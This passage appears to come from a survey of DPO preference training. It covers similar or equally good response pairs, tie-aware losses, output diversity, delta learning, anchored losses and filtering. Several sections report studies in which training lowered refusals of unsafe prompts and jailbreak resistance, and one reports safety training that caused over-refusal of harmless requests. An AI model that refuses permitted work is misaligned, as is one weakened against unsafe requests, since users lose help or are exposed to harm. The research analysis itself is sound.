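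Filtering also meant much less training. Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. If the filtered runs also lasted one epoch, they made a single update, compared with about twelve on the full data. Fewer updates could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much the similarity score contributes.

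The success of the varied responses can't be credited to variety alone, because every pair was also now mixed, the text came from other models, and the learning rate was a fifth of the original.

### Similarity does the damage

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had on the full data. DPO can't have caused the drop on the non-refusal pairs by pushing down good refusals, because those pairs contain no refusals. In both kinds of pair, the two responses are alike, and both kinds tend to have higher similarity scores than mixed pairs.

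However, similarity doesn't fully explain the direction of the change. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can move it toward "Yes", the opposite of both. By the same logic, training on two compliant answers should have moved the models toward refusing, but they refused less. Perhaps they learned something general from compliant answers being preferred, even though the exact answers they were trained on became less likely. Or perhaps refusal is easily weakened. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had that effect. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

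### High-scoring pairs can still train well

A large study of ordinary requests seems to suggest the opposite. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 open models and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each from 0 to 9. They used DPO to train an 8B Llama model on sets of 30,000 pairs. The chosen responses scored higher in some sets than in others, but the gaps between chosen and rejected scores had the same distribution in every set, so a pair scored 9 and 7 in one set would correspond to a pair scored 3 and 1 in another.

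Models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 outperformed models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, by an average of 9.35 points across a range of benchmarks and by 17.1 points on ArenaHard. The main findings also held with other prompts and another scoring model.

With the gaps held fixed, a better winner comes with a better loser, so we can't tell from this test which one helped. Pan and colleagues argue that the better winner accounts for most of the improvement. In their idealized DPO solution, described earlier, if the rejected responses are samples from the reference model and β is 1, the trained policy reproduces the chosen responses, so a model trained on winners that score 3 would learn to write answers that score 3. They also argue that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse may bring little further benefit.

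In another of He and colleagues' tests, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points between the two responses' scores did best, beating pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The scale ends at 9, so a rejected response in the widest-gap group scored 5 at most, and that group contained no pair with two high scores. A competent rejected response at least doesn't seem to hurt training, although He and colleagues attribute the weak result for wide gaps to overfitting on easy comparisons.

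Both studies can be right because two responses can be equally good without being alike. Two good essays may make the same argument in almost entirely different sentences, while two refusals from one model may be nearly identical. The pairs used by He and colleagues differed in score and mostly came from different models. Most of the pairs used by Razin and colleagues came from a single model and did not differ in the quality that the training was supposed to improve. Displacement also has different consequences in the two cases. A good essay losing probability to another good essay won't show up on a benchmark, but a refusal losing probability to a compliant answer will show up on a safety test.

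The source of the responses mattered in *AIR* too. The best pairs set one of the model's own responses against one from another model, with either able to win. They beat pairs made only from the model's own responses by 2.56 points. He and colleagues then fixed which side always won:

| Pairs | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Either side can win | 29.4 |
| The model's own response always wins | 23.4 |
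| The model's own response always loses | 15.9 |

The untrained model averages 16.9 on the same three benchmarks, so training on pairs in which its own responses were always rejected made it slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that when authorship always determines the label, the model can learn to distinguish who wrote a response instead of what makes one better. DPO then suppresses the model's own way of writing, including whatever was good about it.

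### Two safe answers in a safety reward model

Pairs of similar quality can also mislead a separate reward model. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* used only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response for its safety reward model, because adding the both-safe and both-unsafe pairs made the model worse. When the researchers read the added pairs, they found little difference in safety between the two responses. The paper gives no figures, and the two kinds of pairs were added together, so it is unknown how much of the decline came from the both-safe pairs.

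The ranking loss trains the reward model to give every chosen response a higher safety score than its rejected partner. If both responses are safe, the difference in score has to come from something else, such as tone or length, and the reward model learns to count that as safety.

In 46% of 5,162 medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4% they rated it lower. A safety reward model trained on these preferences would learn nothing useful about harmlessness from almost half of them.

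### Labeling a tie as a tie

Developers often discard close pairs, as the Llama 3 team did. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps them and labels them as ties. This requires replacing the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow ties, with one of two older extensions that do.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive a difference below some threshold α. With m as the margin of A over B,

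P(A wins) = σ(m − α), P(B wins) = σ(−m − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The three outcomes "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" then have probabilities in the ratio

e^(m/2) : 2ν : e^(−m/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equal responses tie half the time in either model.

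A label that names a winner still widens the margin, as in DPO, while a tie label pulls the margin toward zero. The table follows from their gradient formulas. A positive number means a push in A's favor, and all the numbers are then multiplied by β.

| Margin m | DPO, A named the winner | Rao-Kupper, tie | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.32 |
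| 5 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.42 |

At the start of training, the margin is zero and a tied pair has no effect on the model. If an annotator had called the boiling-point pair a tie, training on it would not initially make answer B less likely. Once training on other pairs moves the margin between A and B away from zero, the tie counters that change, two to three times as strongly under Rao-Kupper as under Davidson.

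A margin of zero only keeps the odds between the two responses the same as in the reference model, so both can still become less likely. A tie also doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

#### Ties against the alternatives

Chen and colleagues tested the losses on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a 7B model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, whether those scores were high or low. For summarization, they used a DPO-trained model to find the closest pair for each prompt.

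Picking a winner in each tied pair gave worse results than discarding the ties, at nearly every distance from the reference model. Labeling the pairs as ties produced translations and summaries of about the same quality as discarding them, and kept the policy closer to the reference model.

The margins on new Chinese-English translation pairs, with β at 0.1, show what less drift means:

| Treatment of ties in training | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
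|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Forced to have a winner | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Labeled, Rao-Kupper | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Labeled, Davidson | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Discarding ties avoids training the model to rank one of two equally good translations below the other, but the model develops strong preferences between such translations anyway. Chen and colleagues found that it usually assigned a probability close to 1 that one of them was better. When the training data included labeled ties, the margins stayed near zero on unseen pairs. So a developer who wants to keep several good answers available has a reason to collect ties, even if benchmark scores don't improve.

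*Beyond Pairs* (2026) introduces GraphDPO, a method that uses tied responses without a tie term. It sorts several responses to a prompt into levels of quality and compares only responses on different levels. Two equally good answers add no loss against each other, but both still count as winners over the answers below them. In ordinary pairs, a good answer that loses its only comparison never appears as a winner. GraphDPO doesn't fix the odds between tied answers, though, so training on other comparisons can still shift those odds.

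### Does preference training narrow the range of good answers?

If training makes good answers less likely, models should produce fewer of them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open 7B models with published checkpoints from each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computed how much the answers differed in meaning.

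In the Instruct line, which answers directly, imitating good answers removed 38% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 23 percentage points. In the Think line, which reasons before answering, imitation removed 62% and left little for DPO to remove, so DPO removed only another 4 points. On a few math and code tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Correct answers did become more alike, but these figures don't show that rejected responses were the cause, because DPO also changes the probability of the chosen responses and the two lines used different preference data.

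There is a theoretical reason to be wary of comparisons between good answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which correct solutions are preferred to incorrect ones, and finds that DPO then evens out the probabilities of the correct ones. DPO doesn't encourage conceptually different solutions in this case, but it doesn't favor one correct solution over another either. It can come to favor one kind when correct answers are compared with each other and that kind is repeatedly preferred.

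*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes research showing that annotators tend to favor responses that a base model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. An unusual but correct answer would then lose repeatedly, and collecting more labels would only confirm the preference. This is the most plausible way for pairs of good responses to reduce the variety of a model's output, but how much of the measured narrowing they cause remains a matter of hypothesis. Narrowing isn't inevitable, since the same paper finds that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

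Other evidence of narrowing is more anecdotal. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO-trained model gave 16 responses to one story title. The responses used few distinct words, and a handful of those words dominated.

*ECHO* (2026) traces an extreme form of narrowing, in which one token takes over the model's output, to training that shifted the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in almost the same direction. Adding this shift to an untrained model caused the same collapse on every test prompt. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero on 60 prompts.

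A control trained without the ranking term also developed a shared shift, but no token's score rose by more than 3.4. This suggests that the ranking term is part of the cause, and a loss that depends only on the difference between two responses can't directly counter a shift they share. But the experiment examined what the two responses have in common inside the model and didn't test whether the rejected ones were good.

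### Refusing too little and too much

Preference training can also make models refuse fewer unsafe prompts when it isn't aimed at safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 9.1 percentage points in one model and by 6.8 points in another that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. The effect of the same preference data therefore depended on what the model had learned earlier. Pairs whose responses were similar or both good may have contributed to the drops, but the comparison doesn't test this because both models trained on the same pairs.

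Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on pairs selected by standard sampling raised the rate of safe responses to 100%, but accuracy on a test of over-refusal fell as low as 51.8%. Building the pairs another way gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal.

The choice of pairs clearly matters, as it did with Lyu and Rahmani's two sets of labels, but in both studies the chosen responses changed along with the rejected ones. To isolate the effect of the rejected responses, an experimenter would have to keep the chosen responses fixed and replace good rejected responses with bad ones that are just as similar to the chosen ones.

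The refusals a model learns to imitate can also cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. Those trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than the other two groups, with safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. A model that declines harmless requests after preference training may therefore have learned to do so from the refusals it imitated, rather than from comparisons in which a helpful answer was rejected.

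## Pairs in which both responses are bad

Suppose two answers to the boiling-point question give 90 °C and 50 °C, and the annotator picks 90 °C as the less wrong. The rejected answer is indeed bad, but the "chosen" label is misleading because 90 °C is also wrong. Training makes 90 °C more probable relative to 50 °C, although both should become less probable. Such pairs are common in the part of PKU-SafeRLHF that Kumar and colleagues re-labeled, where their judge rated 82% of the chosen responses unsafe.

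A pair in which both responses are bad contains no right answer to imitate. Suppose the question is the boiling point of water at sea level, and 90 °C is preferred to 50 °C. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting where each response's probability can change separately, DPO does not push a response's probability up or down if that response never appears in the comparisons. In that setting, training on this pair would not help the model learn to answer 100 °C. But in a real network all responses share parameters, so training the model to prefer 90 to 50 could also make it more likely to answer 100, or to overshoot and answer 130.

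### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. They first tested this using the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9, and they trained it on answers with only two or three.

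| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 against 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowered the number of headings it wrote. Training it to prefer those answers to ones with fewer headings raised the number far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The model had learned to add headings but not how many to use, so the same result would be a failure if the goal were a readable answer.

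The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. DPO raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. In another test, they used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

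Geng and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through fine-tuning but not preference training. For preference training, its developers use responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues instead used about 265,000 pairs, always marking a small model's response as preferred over an even smaller model's, without judging the individual responses.

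| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's average on 11 benchmarks | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | (various strong models) | 63.0 |

Tülu started at 57.2, so all three weak datasets improved its score, and the best one matched the original recipe. The same pairing also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo-2-7B.

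These responses were weak, but many were not bad. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses from Qwen 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, and the original ones 4.44. Qwen 3B was also much better than Tülu in some subjects, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark when Tülu scored 31.2. The GSM8K math problems are a cleaner test because Qwen 1.5B solves fewer of them (66.2%) than Tülu does (76.0%). Training Tülu with Qwen 1.5B's answers as the chosen ones still raised its score to 79.8%.

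Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how the size of the gap affects training. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse than it was before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, which are also much stronger than Tülu. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behavior.

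### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with logistic regression, which here classifies a point x by the sign of its dot product with a vector θ. One vector, θ*, is always right. Two imperfect teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label each point, and the student learns to prefer θ_c's label. When the teachers agree, the two pushes on the student cancel. When they disagree, the student moves toward θ_c's label. Averaged over normally distributed points, it moves in the direction

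θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖.

A vector's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. The better teacher therefore has a larger component along θ*, so subtracting the worse teacher from the better one leaves a positive component in that direction, even if both teachers are poor.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. But random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the teachers' errors are unlikely to reinforce the student's much. Geng and colleagues prove that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

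The improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%. Training further in the same direction would eventually bring it down to 57%, below both teachers. The theorem explains why the direction can be right and why training has to stop in time, but it doesn't account for a six-point gain on language benchmarks.

### Answers that are all wrong

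Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained on pairs in which both responses were wrong. They used questions with known answers, sampled ten answers per question from each of three models, and removed every correct one. The remaining answers could still differ in how wrong they were. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than one of 11.

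Language models can rank bad answers, but not very well. The best method had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps. It ordered 70.9% of those pairs correctly. Picking the longer answer did slightly worse than chance.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment. The table shows the share of correct answers after training. The third column is for training on the pairs with the widest gap according to GPT-4o, and the last column is for training on pairs with one correct answer.

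| Task | Before | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge puzzles | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |

Training only on pairs of wrong answers doubled the share of correct answers on shortest-path problems but had almost no effect on the two multiple-choice tasks. Training on pairs whose preferred answer was correct did help a great deal on the puzzles. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the one-point gains could be due to chance.

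The model found 22.6% of the shortest paths when trained on the true ranking of the wrong answers, fewer than when trained on GPT-4o's imperfect ranking. Only the GPT-4o pairs had wide gaps between their two answers, which may matter more than a few reversed labels. But the main experiments include no control with the ranking reversed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking.

### The case for better chosen responses

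Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT to test their view that DPO depends mainly on good chosen responses. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained on different pairings of these responses.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / second-best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
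| Second-best / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Second-worst / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Much better rejected responses lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points, while much worse chosen responses lowered it by 10.7. Worse chosen responses also narrow the gap in quality within a pair, so Pan and colleagues separated these effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed similar, but a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses stayed the same. In the *AIR* experiments, pairs with higher scores also trained better models at the same gap.

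They also give a theoretical reason, based on the case where the chosen responses are fixed and the model itself writes the rejected ones as training proceeds. With a small β, the DPO coefficient stays near β/2 for every pair. The average of ∇log π over a model's own samples is zero, because its probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient terms from the rejected responses cancel on average. DPO then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test of this, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and fine-tuning scored 35.8.

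#### Whether the two findings conflict

The cancellation depends on where the rejected responses come from. In delta learning, a weaker model writes them, so lowering their probability has its own net effect on the model being trained.

Under Pan and colleagues' general formula for the DPO optimum, a model can surpass its chosen responses. Suppose correct answers make up 30% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and the starting model is right half the time. The formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, so a correct answer is chosen over a wrong one in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of pairs, and a wrong answer over a correct one in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If we treat "correct" and "wrong" as the only two responses, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (24/14)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model goes from 50% to 63% correct, although only 30% of the chosen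 responses were correct. With β at 0.1, it reaches 99.5%. The trained policy reproduces the chosen responses only in the special case described earlier.

The formula can't explain gains from pairs that contain no correct answers, such as Yao and colleagues' shortest-path pairs. Those gains must come from how the network generalizes.

The experimental results also conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Even the pairs of second-worst and worst responses doubled Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, as delta learning predicts. On GSM8K, the scores for all four datasets in the table were within 1.4 points of each other. The quality of the chosen response made the largest difference on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole answers. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks and found that improving the chosen responses added little once they were as good as the starting model's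 own. Below that level, quality still mattered in their tests, since Qwen 1.5B's responses helped less than the size of the gap would suggest.

Training on weak pairs can make a model worse. When Pan and colleagues trained Tülu on 4,603 prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the pairs of second-worst and worst responses lowered its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 74.3 to 66.5.

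#### A gap in the wrong direction

A larger model is usually better, but not in every respect. Qwen 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7, in the same run that gave the best benchmark average. Geng and colleagues conjecture that Tülu learned this difference between the Qwen models as well.

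That can't be the full explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though their chosen responses came from the more resistant model. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all these datasets share and which may offer few useful safety contrasts.

The standard used to compare the responses also matters. A less wrong answer about a path is closer to the right one, and moving further in the same direction may reach it. But in the PKU-SafeRLHF example about hiding a license plate, a less harmful set of tips still helps the user steal gas. Training on such pairs might lead the model to refuse, or it might only teach the model to give milder tips. Yao and colleagues' main experiments tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety, so they don't show which would happen.

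### Pushing both responses down

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compare the chosen response with the model instead of with the rejected response. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, it may get worse by learning to produce a winner worth 8, even if the loser was worth 6. They propose two losses, with r_w and r_l as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

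APO-zero: −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
APO-down: σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits pairs whose chosen response is better than the model's own answers. APO-down is for pairs whose chosen response is worse. At the start of training, it lowers only the rejected response's probability, because its two pushes on the chosen response cancel. Once a gap opens between the two responses' rewards, it lowers both probabilities. For example, when the chosen response's reward r_w is 0 and the rejected response's reward r_l is −2, it pushes the chosen response down with a strength of 0.145 and the rejected one with a strength of 0.105.

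D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the original pairs, models weaker than Llama wrote about 80% of the winners. In a second dataset, the winners were Llama's own answers with small improvements by GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the best change in score among 18 saved versions of each model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

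| Chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |

The average over all 18 versions ranks the losses in the same order. Choosing a loss that raises or lowers the winners' likelihood according to their quality matters, but it isn't enough. When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising Llama's, APO-zero lowered the score by 1.70 points, while fine-tuning on the same winners raised it by 2.45. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the two responses.

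D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also judge responses relative to the model being trained. If that model usually complies with dangerous requests, a slightly less harmful answer counts as an improvement, and APO-zero would make it more likely. Each training run applies one loss to the whole dataset, although some winners will be better than the model and others worse. The researchers suggest using a reward model to choose the loss for each pair.

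### Requiring the winner to pass

The most direct way to restore an absolute standard is to discard pairs whose winner fails it. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, do this in a method for repairing unsafe models. They train a short sequence of 50 vectors, which a user places in front of every prompt, and leave the model itself unchanged. A safer model writes the chosen responses and the unsafe one writes the rejected responses. With S as a risk score, a pair has to meet two conditions:

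|S(y_l) − S(y_w)| > τ_margin and S(y_w) < τ_winner.

The second condition removes pairs that rank one harmful answer above another. The first removes pairs with little difference in safety, including most pairs of safe responses. As written, the first condition uses the absolute difference, so it would also keep a pair whose winner is the riskier response if the winner is below the threshold.

For training on refusals, Arif and colleagues use a stricter rule and keep a pair only if the classifier Llama Guard 3 labels the winner safe and the loser unsafe. The repaired models then resisted harmful requests about as well as the safer model. The main experiments don't compare filtered with unfiltered pairs, so we don't know how much the filter helped.

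Filtering removes few pairs when a safe model writes the preferred responses, but far more when the data already exists. Based on the labels from Kumar and colleagues' judge, the stricter rule would keep 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they examined and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs. On graded tasks, a threshold would also discard the kind of pairs that helped with shortest paths.

### Letting the labeler refuse both

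A filter needs a separate judge. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead let the labelers set the standard by picking response A, response B or neither. They treat "neither" as an outside option, economists' term for choosing to buy nothing.

Let r_A and r_B be the rewards of the two responses, and C the reward of refusing both, which can differ between prompts. The labeler adds random noise to all three and picks the highest. With the usual assumption about the noise, the probability of picking A is

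e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^C).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^C, and writing R for a response's reward minus C, gives

P(A) = e^(R_A) / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)), P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(R_A), so R_A is the log-odds of picking A over refusing. It is zero when the labeler is equally likely to pick A or refuse. In ordinary comparisons, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability of picking either response, but here it changes how often the labeler refuses.

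| R_A and R_B | A preferred, if the labeler picks one | Labeler refuses both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 73% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| −5 and −6 | 73% | 99% |

The model underestimates how often a labeler would refuse both responses when the two are similar. A response that a labeler would refuse half the time has an R of zero. Offered two identical copies of it, a real person would still refuse both half the time, but the formula gives a refusal probability of one third. Rho and Lee consider the assumption behind the formula a tolerable approximation. It is least accurate for pairs such as two near-identical refusals written by one model.

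They tested the method on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of the labelers and counting positive reviews as acceptable. A small model, Gemma 3 270M, wrote continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With one continuation per prompt, 104 unacceptable reviews scored above zero. With 32 per prompt, the number rose to 210, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad review that the reward model overrates.

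Rho and Lee then raised the score threshold as the pool grew. They generated 16 continuations, stopped if the best one scored above 0.60, and otherwise generated 16 more and required 0.75. This cut the number of unacceptable reviews that passed from 210 to 63, with almost no loss in average quality. The reward model behind the earlier figure was already trained with the outside option, so the improvement came from the higher threshold, though the outside option provided the scale for setting it.

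Knowing the zero point doesn't by itself change what a policy learns. Subtracting C from every reward for a prompt leaves the best RLHF policy unchanged, because C cancels out just as Z does in DPO. A developer has to use the information in some other way, for example by dropping pairs whose winner scores below zero or by having the system decline to answer when every candidate does. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset offered its annotators the label "Neither response is valid" but used it only to remove those pairs, so the reward model never learned from those judgments.
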